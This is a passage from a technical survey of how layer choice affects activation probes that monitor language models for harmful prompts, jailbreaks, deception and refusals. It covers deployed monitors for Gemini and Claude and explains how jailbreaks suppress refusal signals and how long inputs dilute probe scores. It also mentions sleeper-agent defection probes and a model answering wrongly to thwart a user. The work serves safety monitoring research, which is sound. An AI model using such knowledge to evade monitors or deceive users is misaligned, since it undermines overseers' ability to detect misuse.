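No one has relabelled a deception dataset and repeated the sweep to see how far the best layer moves, but the hazardous questions show how labels could affect the result. An early version of that dataset told the model to reply with a single letter and counted a wrong letter as a lie. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then openly told the user that it was trying to disrupt their plan. It seems to have been refusing within the required format rather than deceiving the user. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the prompts, and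 other models may respond to them differently. If some labels still mark refusals, the better layer for this dataset could be the one where refusal is easiest to detect.

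## Harmful prompts compared across nine models and all their layers

Harmful requests are easier to label than lies because the label depends on what the user asks, not what the model believes, so larger comparisons are possible. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) probed every layer of nine instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. The harmful and harmless prompts came from seven safety benchmarks, and the probes read the last token of each prompt, before the model wrote anything.

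### One layer or all of them

For their single-layer baseline, Sim and Park trained a logistic regression at each layer and kept the layer with the highest AUROC on validation examples from the training data. They compared it with probes that use every layer. The simplest feeds the per-layer regression scores into a second logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each layer. A class-mean version scores each layer along the difference between the average harmful and average harmless states.

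Geometry-Lite, the paper's method, calculates three margins at each layer. A margin is positive if the hidden state looks harmless and negative if it looks harmful. The first margin compares the state's distances to the two class averages, the second compares its distances to the eight nearest training examples in each class, and the third is the logistic regression score. The method summarizes each margin's values across the layers with 13 numbers and trains a final classifier on all 39.

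The results, averaged over the nine models, were:

| Probe | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at a 3% false-positive rate | AUROC on a held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.933 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 56.4% | 0.842 |
| All layers, class means | 0.911 | 46.6% | 0.889 |
| All layers, logistic regression | 0.954 | 64.1% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 64.3% | 0.898 |

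Choosing a layer improved AUROC by only 0.008 over always using the last one. Using every layer, as Geometry-Lite does, added another 0.013 or 0.014. At a 3% false-positive rate, Geometry-Lite caught 7.9 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the best single layer. On the three most difficult benchmarks, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the advantage nearly disappeared, with Geometry-Lite catching 20.6% and the best single layer 20.0%.

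Sim and Park do not report which layer they selected in each model, so their results can't support a rule about relative depth. The choice of layer mattered more in some models than in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the selected layer and the last layer both scored 0.947, while in the three Gemma models the selected layer scored about 0.015 higher than the last. On the three difficult benchmarks, the layer selected for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than the last layer, scoring 0.875 compared with 0.888.

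The last column of the table comes from a harder test, in which Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The single-layer probe's performance fell the most. With WildJailbreak held out, its AUROC on the smallest Qwen model was 0.600, compared with 0.905 for the all-layer logistic regression. They chose the layer using only the other six benchmarks, but the low score could be due to the direction the probe learned at that layer as well as to the choice of layer.

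The class-mean probe was the weakest on familiar benchmarks but did much better on new ones. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, it scored 0.877 when the benchmark was held out, against 0.751 for the best single layer and 0.799 for the all-layer logistic regression. To explain this, Sim and Park measured the gap between the average scores of the two classes, relative to the spread within each class. When they held out a difficult benchmark, the gap for logistic regression fell from 2.80 on the training data to 0.85 on the new benchmark, while the gap for class means fell only from 1.06 to 0.95. Logistic regression apparently fits features specific to the training benchmarks. Sim and Park did not report results for a single-layer class-mean probe on held-out benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from using more layers.

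### Position matters more than movement

A multi-layer probe could track how a prompt's hidden state moves through the network, or check at each layer which side of the boundary it is on. Suppose a harmful prompt has margins of −3, −2, −3 and −2 at four layers, and a harmless one has 2, 3, 2 and 3. Both margins change by +1, −1 and +1 between layers, so a probe can tell the prompts apart only by which side they are on, and any one of the four layers shows that.

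Real prompts were closer to this example than to one where movement is decisive. Using only summaries of position, such as the lowest margin and the share of layers on the harmful side, Geometry-Lite had an AUROC of 0.954. Using only movement towards the harmful side, it scored 0.900, and adding movement to position raised the score by just 0.001. In the last third of the layers, the changes separated the two classes only 4.7% as well as the margins themselves did. (The position summaries include the net change from the first layer to the last, so the division isn't perfectly clean.)

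This is probably because a hidden state adds up all earlier updates, while the change between two layers contains only the latest one. Sim and Park trained a neural network on the changes in the full hidden state, and it did better than the movement summaries, with an AUROC of 0.945. But those changes add up to the last state minus the first, so such a network can recover most of the position.

If the signal persists across layers, a multi-layer probe probably helps mostly by reading the same signal several times, so that the errors partly cancel. A few well-spaced layers might then do nearly as well as all of them, but Sim and Park compared only one layer with the full set.

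Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, let a probe learn how much weight to give each of the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B. On prompts that the probe correctly classified as toxic, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28, or 61% to 100% of depth. On correctly classified harmless prompts, most of it was on the last two layers. No single layer dominated across the groups. The weights show which layers the probe used, but not necessarily every layer where the information is available, because training may give nearly all the weight to one of two layers that contain the same signal.

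### Layers that produce refusals

Other researchers do name particular layers, but they chose them for their effect on refusals. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token's hidden states for pairs of prompts. In the early layers, a harmless and a harmful prompt are about as similar as two harmless ones. The two similarities diverge in the middle layers of models with safety training, but not in the original models before that training.

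To find the limits of this block, Li, Yao and colleagues multiplied the weights of a range of layers by a constant and counted how many harmless questions the model refused. The questions contained dangerous-sounding words, as in "How to kill the process?" If extending the range by one layer increased the refusals, they counted that layer as a safety layer. This measure finds layers that make a model refuse more of these questions when amplified, which is not evidence that the layers recognise intent. Baek also points out, in seminar slides on the paper, that it tested few models, on a private dataset of only 721 items.

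Arditi and colleagues used a different intervention. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studies 13 chat models. For every layer, and for every token of the chat template that follows the user's request, they subtracted the average hidden state for 128 harmless requests from the average for 128 harmful ones. This gave many candidate directions per model, and they tested each on 32 further requests of each kind:

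- Removing the direction from every layer should make the model stop refusing harmful requests. They chose the candidate with the largest effect.
- Adding it at its own layer should make the model refuse harmless requests.
- Removing it should barely change the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers. A direction from later layers might only suppress particular words, such as the "I" in "I cannot".

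None of these conditions measures how well a direction detects harmful prompts. The chosen layers were between 26% and 78% of the way through the models, and their relative depth varied even within one family. In the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the chosen depths were 44%, 65% and 26%.

Three models appear in both studies:

| Model | Number of layers | Safety layers | Layer of the refusal direction |
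|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 6–12 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 6–14 | 14 |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 6–11 | 10 |

The refusal direction comes from the end of the safety block, or one layer before it. This match suggests that the block writes a refusal signal into the residual stream and has nearly completed it by the end of the block, though the comparison covers only three models and the two groups may number layers slightly differently. A probe for that signal could then work at the end of the block or well after it, so the safety layers may not be the best ones to read.

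Both results leave questions about refusals open. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that 11 kinds of refusal have distinct directions, with safety refusals more similar to one another than to refusals of unclear or impossible requests. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) notes that other researchers define the safety-relevant part of a model as a set of individual weights or neurons instead of a block of layers, and argues that the field has not agreed on what such a part should be.

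### Reading harm or the coming refusal

A model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a probe trained on ordinary examples could be detecting either the harm or the coming refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by collecting harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They then checked whether the hidden states for these requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for accepted harmless ones.

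The answer depended on which token's state was read. At the last token of the user's request, accepted harmful requests were closer to refused harmful ones. At the last token of the chat template, a few tokens later, they were closer to accepted harmless ones. Refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. So the state at the request's last token mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and the state at the template's last token mainly reflected whether the model was about to refuse. In a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers say they also checked neighbouring positions and found the pattern for harm only at the request's last token.

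They also intervened on the model. After a harmless request, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". A commenter on the post objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal, because it answers the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may only promote words typical of refusals. That possibility weakens the claim that the direction represents a decision to refuse, but the experiment still shows that the two directions have different effects.

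The distinction matters most for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harm signal largely intact. A probe for upcoming refusals would therefore miss the requests that the model was about to answer. Their detector compares the state at the request's last token with the two groups. On jailbreaks that persuaded Qwen2 to comply, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

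Sim and Park apply the chat template before they read the last prompt token, so their probes probably read a template token, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal signals. They label each prompt by whether it is harmful, not by what the model did, and they do not report separate results for harmful prompts that the model would have accepted. Their high scores could therefore depend partly on refusal signals. Moving the probe back a few tokens could fix this, but changing the layer might not.

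### A single best layer and a wide plateau

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, argue that one well-chosen layer is enough. They tested eight models with at most 3 billion parameters, four of them text encoders such as BERT. At each layer, they fitted a direction by linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction w that makes the gap between the class averages large relative to the spread within each class:

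w ∝ S⁻¹(μ_unsafe − μ_safe)

Here μ is a class average and S measures the spread within the classes. They fitted this on 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts, tested it on 50 more of each, and selected the layer with the highest AUROC. They then classified prompts with a separate linear probe on that layer.

The selected layer's AUROC on the test data was always within 0.015 of the best layer's, but many layers often score that close. In Llama 3.2 3B, roughly 20 of the 29 depths tested, counting the input vectors as layer 0, did so on prompts about education and human resources, so a random choice would have succeeded about two times in three. On social media prompts, only layers between about 36% and 61% of depth were that close. The best layer also differed between tasks. In Qwen2 1.5B, it was at about 60% of depth for social media and in the last few layers for prompt injection, where text is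 written to override the model's instructions. At 60% of depth, though, the AUROC for prompt injection was only about 0.01 below its peak.

Ermellino and colleagues also claim to show that the model uses the direction they found. They moved the hidden states of unsafe prompts along the probe's own direction and gave them back to the same probe, which then classified nearly all of them as safe. The arithmetic guarantees this result. Subtracting α units along w changes the probe's score to

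w·(h − αw/‖w‖) + b = w·h + b − α‖w‖

so a large enough α always brings the score below the threshold. A probe that detected full stops would pass the same test. Arditi and colleagues' intervention is much stronger evidence, because they let the model continue from the altered states and checked whether it refused.

### Wording and intent

In BERT, Ermellino and colleagues' probe already had an AUROC of 0.97 on education prompts and 0.98 on human resources prompts at layer 0, before any attention, and no later layer did noticeably better. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to separate safe from unsafe prompts in these two sets, so the scores mainly reflect wording.

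Using later layers helped more on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech that mostly avoids explicit slurs. BERT's AUROC rose from 0.73 at layer 0 to 0.79 in its last layers. AUROC can therefore be nearly the same at every layer for prompts with obvious vocabulary, even if the choice of layer matters for subtler prompts.

XSTest is a more direct check because its harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, so a probe that only looked for dangerous words would score close to 0.5. With XSTest held out of training, Sim and Park's single-layer probe scored 0.975 and Geometry-Lite scored 0.996, so both must use more than a list of dangerous words. They may still be detecting that the model is about to refuse, since a model that handles XSTest well refuses the harmful prompts and answers the others.

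As with the deception datasets, a high AUROC within XSTest doesn't show how many of its harmless prompts a monitor would flag if its threshold were set on ordinary requests. The same single-layer method that scored 0.975 on XSTest scored only 0.751 on ToxicChat. Harmful requests were evidently harder to detect in what real users write than in a test built around misleading words.

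## Probes built to screen live traffic

A monitor for live traffic runs on every conversation, and nearly all of them are harmless. Developers of three such monitors chose very different layers. A probe that detects dangerous situations reads one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, which its developers found with a sweep. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini read the layer halfway through the model, and Anthropic's probe for Claude reads every layer. All three groups also tested the probe as a filter that passes some cases to a slower language model. More false alarms are acceptable from a filter than from a monitor that blocks users by itself.

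### Layer 31 of 80

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake by the model could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. To compare layers, the researchers trained probes on four-fifths of these examples and tested them on the rest, rotating until every example had been used for testing. They chose layer 31, at 39% of the model's depth. In a later comparison, accuracy peaked at layer 30 and then declined slowly, so choosing a layer slightly deeper would have lowered accuracy only a little. Both comparisons used the synthetic examples, so they don't show which layer is best for real conversations.

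The probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on six datasets from other sources, including medical transcripts and red-teaming prompts in several languages. It performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe is better suited to filtering than to working alone.

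Better training data improved the probes a lot without any change of layer. McKenzie and colleagues report in their summary of the work that adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the language models scored.

Performance also depended on which tokens the probe read. Probes on the last token did consistently badly, while probes that averaged over all tokens came close to the best method. Tillman and Mossing had found that the last token beat the average in GPT-4o. The difference may come from the tasks, because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation.

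### Halfway through Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. Every probe in the study reads the layer halfway through the model. The paper doesn't explain this choice or report results for other layers, and it lists the lack of a comparison with probes that read all layers among its limitations.

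The researchers instead varied pooling, the way a probe combines many tokens into one score. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, in which the harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of software code. The results at the same layer were:

| Pooling method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
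|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens, linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average of the token scores, using learned weights. The windowed version computes this average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result.

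Averaging token scores fails when a short harmful request is buried in a long input. Suppose a request has 100 tokens that each score 3, and the code around it has 900,000 tokens that each score −1. The request averages 3 on its own, but the average over the whole input is −0.9996, almost the same as the −1 for code with no request in it. Learned weights help only if they stay concentrated on the request among so many other tokens.

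Taking the maximum score avoids this dilution but gives harmless text more chances to raise a false alarm. If one stretch of harmless text in 100,000 scores above the threshold by accident, a prompt with 1,000 independent stretches triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a prompt with 900,000 almost always does. One of the maximum-based probes flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Averaging within short windows makes false alarms rarer because several neighbouring tokens have to score highly together.

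Kramár and colleagues tested probes only at the halfway layer, so their results can't show how much a different layer would have helped. But windowed pooling alone cut the share of long attacks the attention probe missed from 87.9% to 3.0%, so the halfway layer contained enough information to detect most of them. With that pooling, a better layer could reduce the miss rate by at most another three percentage points on this test. Training on long prompts worked slightly better than windowed pooling but raised the training cost 22-fold.

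The linear probe might have scored higher with a different training setup. On other datasets, a linear probe trained with the same setup scored well below an ordinary logistic regression, probably because the researchers had tuned the setup for larger probes. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two attention probes.

Kramár and colleagues also tested shifts other than longer prompts. The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks. The researchers conclude that a probe needs both good pooling and varied training data to handle new kinds of input.

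Performance was measured by a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The windowed probe's error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When false alarms counted 50 times as much as missed attacks, the probe's error was 0.9% and Flash's was 1.3%. Combining the two, with Flash judging the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, gave the lowest error, although the error bars were wide.

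### Every layer of Claude

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At each token, its probe joins the hidden states h₁ to h_L from all L layers into one long vector:

score = w·[h₁; h₂; …; h_L] + b = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_L·h_L + b

This probe sums the outputs of one linear probe per layer. All the weights are trained together, so training determines how much each layer counts. The probe can also give neighbouring layers opposite weights, which lets it read what a single layer added to the residual stream.

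Of the three projects, only the one by Cunningham and colleagues compared different sets of layers on attacks by people. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges between Claude Sonnet 4 and red-teamers (people who try to break a system to test it) whose work they had kept out of the training data. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read every layer, and more succeeded whenever the probe read fewer. Geometry-Lite also did better when it used all layers. The comparison was about how many layers to read, so it doesn't support choosing any particular depth.

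The probe also depends on an unusual training method. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the reply while Claude is still writing it. If an exchange starts harmlessly and turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the probe to give the harmless beginning a high score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens and weighted each token's training loss in proportion to

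exp(average score)

The weighting gives a token with a low score almost no effect on training, so the probe can treat the beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight. Removing either the averaging or the weighting let more attacks through, and removing both let the most through.

In the full system, the probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05%, which would have ended in refusals. The relevant test for this probe is therefore how many attacks it catches when it can escalate about one exchange in twenty, a much easier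 standard than a 1% false-positive rate.

In an earlier version, a small language model did the initial screening and used about 77% of the system's compute. Replacing it with the probe reduced the system's compute use by a factor of about eight. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the defence now adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

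Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, and five in 569,000 on the version without a probe. With so few cases, the difference in rates could be due to chance. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, a weakness that doesn't show in the average figures.

### The cost of an early, late or extra layer

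The table below estimates the compute and storage needed to probe Llama 3.3 70B, whose hidden states have 8,192 entries. The estimates are for a linear probe, with two operations and two bytes of storage per entry. The six-layer row uses the layer spacing of Hollinsworth and colleagues' deception probes.

| Layers read | Operations per token | Storage for 100,000 tokens | Share of the forward pass needed |
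|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31 | 16,384 | 1.6 GB | 39% |
| Layer 60 | 16,384 | 1.6 GB | 75% |
| Six layers, from 30% to 90% of depth | 98,304 | 9.8 GB | 90% |
| All 80 layers | 1,310,720 | 131 GB | 100% |

The computation hardly matters. The model itself performs about 140 billion operations per token, so even the all-layer probe adds less than 0.001%.

Storage matters much more, mainly during training. Kramár and colleagues saved the activations from their single layer to disk and reused them, which made it practical for an automated search to try about 2,500 probe designs. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving activations from every layer in and out of fast memory took much longer than recomputing them, so they reran the model during training. Reading one layer therefore makes it easier to experiment with pooling, and pooling made the biggest difference for long prompts to Gemini.

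Once trained, an all-layer linear probe doesn't have to store or move every layer's activations. Its score is a sum with one term per layer, so if a model's layers are spread over several chips, each chip can add up the terms for its own layers and pass on a single number.

A probe on an early layer can return its score before the forward pass ends. If a model takes ten seconds to process a long prompt in one pass, a probe at layer 31 could return its score after about four seconds, while an all-layer probe would take all ten. The advantage is much smaller while the model writes its reply, because each new token takes only a fraction of a second. Stopping the forward pass early also saves little computation overall when the monitor blocks only one exchange in 2,000. None of the three papers gives speed as a reason for its choice of layer.

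A monitor at the end of the network can be more powerful. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model's final layer as a detector. It outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size, while linear probes on intermediate layers only matched a classifier 2% of the model's size. The retrained layer takes more compute than a probe, though, because it runs in addition to the original layer.

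Long conversations don't have to make a probe slower either. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can update its weighted average A as each token arrives, without looking back at earlier ones. If the new token has score v and attention weight e^s, the update is

Z_new = Z + e^s

A_new = A + (e^s / Z_new)(v − A)

where Z is the sum of all the earlier weights. The probe stores only two numbers for each average it keeps, however long the conversation becomes. The windowed version also needs the scores and weights of the last few tokens.

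### When the model changes

A probe is trained on one model's activations, so it can become less accurate when the model is updated, even if users ask the same things. McKenzie and colleagues repeated their layer selection for two other models, testing every fifth layer. The resulting probes had mean AUROCs of 0.887 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.913 on Gemma 3 27B. The procedure therefore carried over well, but the layers have to be tested again for each model.

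A rule such as "halfway through" avoids a sweep over layers but may miss a better layer. An all-layer probe also avoids the sweep, because retraining the probe sets each layer's weight again. But Cunningham and colleagues compared layers on Claude Sonnet 4 and deployed the probe on Sonnet 4.5, so reading every layer of the newer model assumes that the earlier result still holds.

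## How to choose a layer without fooling oneself

Most developers of safety probes either tried some layers and kept the best or chose a layer in advance. The table below compares their choices and adds one more layer sweep. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained linear probes at every layer to predict, just before the model replied, whether it would answer "True" or "False". Accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, under both honest and deceptive instructions.

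| Study and model | What the probe detects | Tokens read | Basis for the choice | Relative depth | Gain over other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell, Llama 2 7B | False statements | Last | Best of five layers | 50% | 12 points of accuracy over the last layer |
| Marks and Tegmark, Llama 2 13B | False statements | Full stop | Activation patching | 38% | Little difference across the middle layers |
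| *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Llama 3.1 8B | Coming answer, "True" or "False" | Last before the reply | Full sweep | 44% | Large over the early layers |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues, sleeper agents | Coming defection | Last of the prompt | Middle of the model | About 50% | No AUROC for other layers |
| von Klinski and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Deception on instruction | Average over the reply | Separate role-play scenarios | 28% | AUROC 0.217 above layer 4 |
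| Boxo and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | Arguments for wrong answers | Last | Full sweep | About 67% | Up to about 40 points of accuracy over the early layers |
| Sim and Park, nine models | Harmful prompts | Last of the prompt | AUROC on validation data | Not reported | AUROC 0.008 above the last layer |
| McKenzie and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | High-stakes conversations | All | Cross-validation on synthetic examples | 39% | Small over neighbouring layers |
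| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Requests for cyberattacks | Windows of ten | Halfway, without a sweep | 50% | No comparison |
| Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | Jailbreaks about weapons | Averages over 16 | All layers, with learned weights | 0–100% | Fewer successful attacks than with fewer layers |

Early layers did badly wherever researchers tried them, except in easy cases such as prompts with obviously harmful vocabulary. The studies agree on little else. Only six of the ten rows are evidence for a particular depth, because in the other four the researchers fixed the layer, read all the layers or did not report which one they selected. The depths in those six rows range from 28% to 67%, and Tillman and Mossing's sweep of GPT-4o favoured 75%. Some of these figures also depend on which layers the researchers tried. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, tested none before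 the halfway point.

The gains are hard to compare because each has a different baseline. They are large over an early layer but often small over a neighbouring layer, and Sim and Park's gain is small even over the last layer. None of these groups used a measure of compression to choose the layer.

### Label-free measures

A measure of compression would be most useful to a developer who has no labelled examples. Skean and colleagues tried this for text embeddings, computing seven measures, including prompt entropy, at every layer of Pythia 410M. All seven correlated strongly with scores on the embedding tasks. Choosing the layer with a measure called DiME, which needs no labels, raised the average score by 3% compared with using the last layer.

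DiME is built from matrix-based entropy, but it doesn't reward compression alone. It takes two copies of each text with different typing errors and checks whether a layer matches the copies better than it matches random pairs. In BERT, two other measures had the strongest correlations, so a developer would also have to know which measure suits the model.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Pythia 410M has only 24 layers, and both the measures and the scores change smoothly with depth. Any quantity that peaks or dips in the middle of the network, even a layer's distance from the midpoint, will correlate with any score that peaks there. A fairer test would compare the chosen layer with a fixed one at 50% of depth, which also requires no labels and is a much stronger baseline than the last layer.

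*Reading Between the Layers* (2026) reports a larger test, on 383 combinations of text encoders and tasks. Its Stable Geometry Index, a formula computed from unlabelled embeddings, improved on the last layer by 1.20 percentage points, which was 40% of the roughly 3 points that a perfect choice would have gained. The index chose one of the three best layers in 51.7% of cases, compared with 38.9% for always using the last layer. The best single measure, from a group that included entropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension, did so in 42.8% of cases, only slightly more often than always using the last layer.

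The test closest to safety monitoring is on hallucinations, where Wang and colleagues turned several explanations for good middle layers into selection rules. One rule chooses the layer with the highest effective rank, on the theory that rich information makes a layer good. Another assumes that compression does, and chooses the layer with the lowest curvature, where the path from one token's state to the next turns least. Neither rule was reliable, nor was choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension. Judging from the curves, this last rule may fail because intrinsic dimension often has a second peak near the output that is higher than the one in the middle.

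Wang and colleagues' own rule picks the layer at the first peak in intrinsic dimension, skipping any small early peak after which the dimension keeps growing. It consistently found layers at or near the best. They devised the rule after examining such curves, so trying it on models and datasets they had not yet seen would be a stronger test. The result also fits poorly with the compression account, because the rule picks a layer where the hidden states vary in unusually many directions.

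### Local intrinsic dimension

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, reached a similar rule from another direction. They estimated a separate dimension for each answer, using its last token's hidden state. If Q₁ to Q_T are the distances from that state to its T nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the basic estimate is

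m = (T − 1) / Σ ln(Q_T / Qⱼ), summed over j from 1 to T − 1

As in the two-neighbour method, more similar distances mean a higher dimension. Yin and colleagues expected false answers to have higher dimensions because these answers mix human text in the prompt with less natural text from the model.

A refined version of the estimate averaged an AUROC of 0.746 on four question-answering datasets with Llama 2 7B. The best method based on the model's uncertainty scored 0.694, and Azaria and Mitchell's trained classifier scored 0.614. Yin and colleagues added up the dimensions of all the answers at each layer. They noticed that detection performance rose and fell with this sum, but one or two layers later, so they chose the layer just after the one where the sum was largest.

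This is a close match between a geometric measure and the detection of false answers, but the detector itself measures dimension. It could work best near the peak because differences in dimension are largest there. A linear probe doesn't measure dimension, so its accuracy may not follow the same curve. Yin and colleagues also show the match only in plots and don't quantify it.

A similar limitation applies to the monitor that Viswanathan and colleagues built from intrinsic dimensions. When they gave it only the first K layers, its accuracy on attack prompts reached about 85% by the time K reached the middle of the model. This shows how many layers the monitor needs, but not that any one of them is best.

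There seems to be no published study that correlates entropy or intrinsic dimension, layer by layer, with the accuracy of probes for deception or harmful intent. Such a study would take little extra computation, because any group that has run a layer sweep already has the hidden states that both measures need. Until someone does it, the best-supported guess from geometry is to monitor layers at or after the first peak in intrinsic dimension. The evidence for this guess comes from work on hallucinations, sentiment and toxic comments.

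### Concepts that peak more than once

All of these rules assume that one region of the network is best. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tested that assumption using labelled examples of seven concepts, such as credibility and negation, in 35 models. At each layer, Henry divided the distance between the two class averages by the spread within the classes. This ratio often peaked at several depths in the network. Henry calls the stretch of layers around each peak a concept allocation zone and found an average of 2.2 zones per concept in each model.

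The paper's history is a reason to be wary of rules that give one relative depth for all models. The first version, from May 2026, reported that concepts peaked in a fairly consistent order across models, with a positive correlation in all 26 base models and a median of 0.47. When Henry recomputed the correlations for the August version, the median was 0.05 and only 17 of 29 models had a positive correlation. None of the framework's seven predictions was confirmed, although Henry reports partial support for the ordering in a later analysis of 17 concepts.

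The companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), examines whether the peak is the right layer to take a direction from. The direction that separates the classes turned by about 73 degrees on average between the start and end of a zone, so a direction fitted at one layer may not work several layers later. Henry proposed reading the direction at the first layer after the zone, where it should have settled. Removing the direction there merged the classes more than removing it at the peak in 341 of 493 cases.

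The layer after the zone is also deeper than the peak, so depth alone could explain this result. Henry therefore compared that layer with control layers at matched depth, and it won only 263 of 493 times, which is consistent with chance. The advantage came from reading later in the network, not from the end of the zone. Other rules for choosing a layer would benefit from the same control.

### The best of 32 noisy scores

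Even a perfectly designed sweep has a statistical problem, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a test set has n positive and n negative examples and the true AUROC is A. A standard approximation to the standard error, the typical size of the error in the measured value, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(A/(2 − A) + 2A²/(1 + A) − 2A²)] / n²

For A = 0.95 and n = 100, this gives (0.0475 + 99 × 0.0254)/10,000, or 0.000256, so the standard error is 0.016. Suppose a model has 32 equally good layers whose errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest of 32 such errors averages 2.07 standard errors, so the highest-scoring layer would score about 0.983 on average, 0.033 above its true value.

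| Examples in each class | Standard error | Average excess of the best of 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

These excesses are upper bounds. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so they tend to misclassify the same examples. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the 0.033 becomes about 0.010. Real differences between layers also reduce the excess, because fewer layers then have a realistic chance of being selected.

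Trying other options besides the layer increases the excess further. A developer who tests four read positions at each of 32 layers chooses from 128 scores, and with 100 examples in each class the bound rises to about 0.04.

Some reported gaps between layers are far too large for this to explain. The instruction probe for Llama 3.3 70B improved by 0.217 between layers 4 and 22, and Llorente-Saguer's harm directions in Qwen2.5 improved by at least 0.17 between the weak layers and the best one. But it could explain the smaller gaps among the good layers. Ermellino and colleagues tested on 50 prompts of each kind, and many layers were within 0.015 of the best, which is less than one standard error at an AUROC of 0.95. Data like that can identify a range of good layers but not a single best one.

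Sim and Park's average gain of 0.008 is small, but it does not have this upward bias, because they chose the layer on validation data and scored it on other data.

If several layers are equally good, the choice among them doesn't affect how well the monitor works. The harm comes from what people conclude afterward. They may publish a score that the monitor won't reach in use, or claim that deception is represented at layer 17 in particular.

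### Separate data for choosing and for reporting

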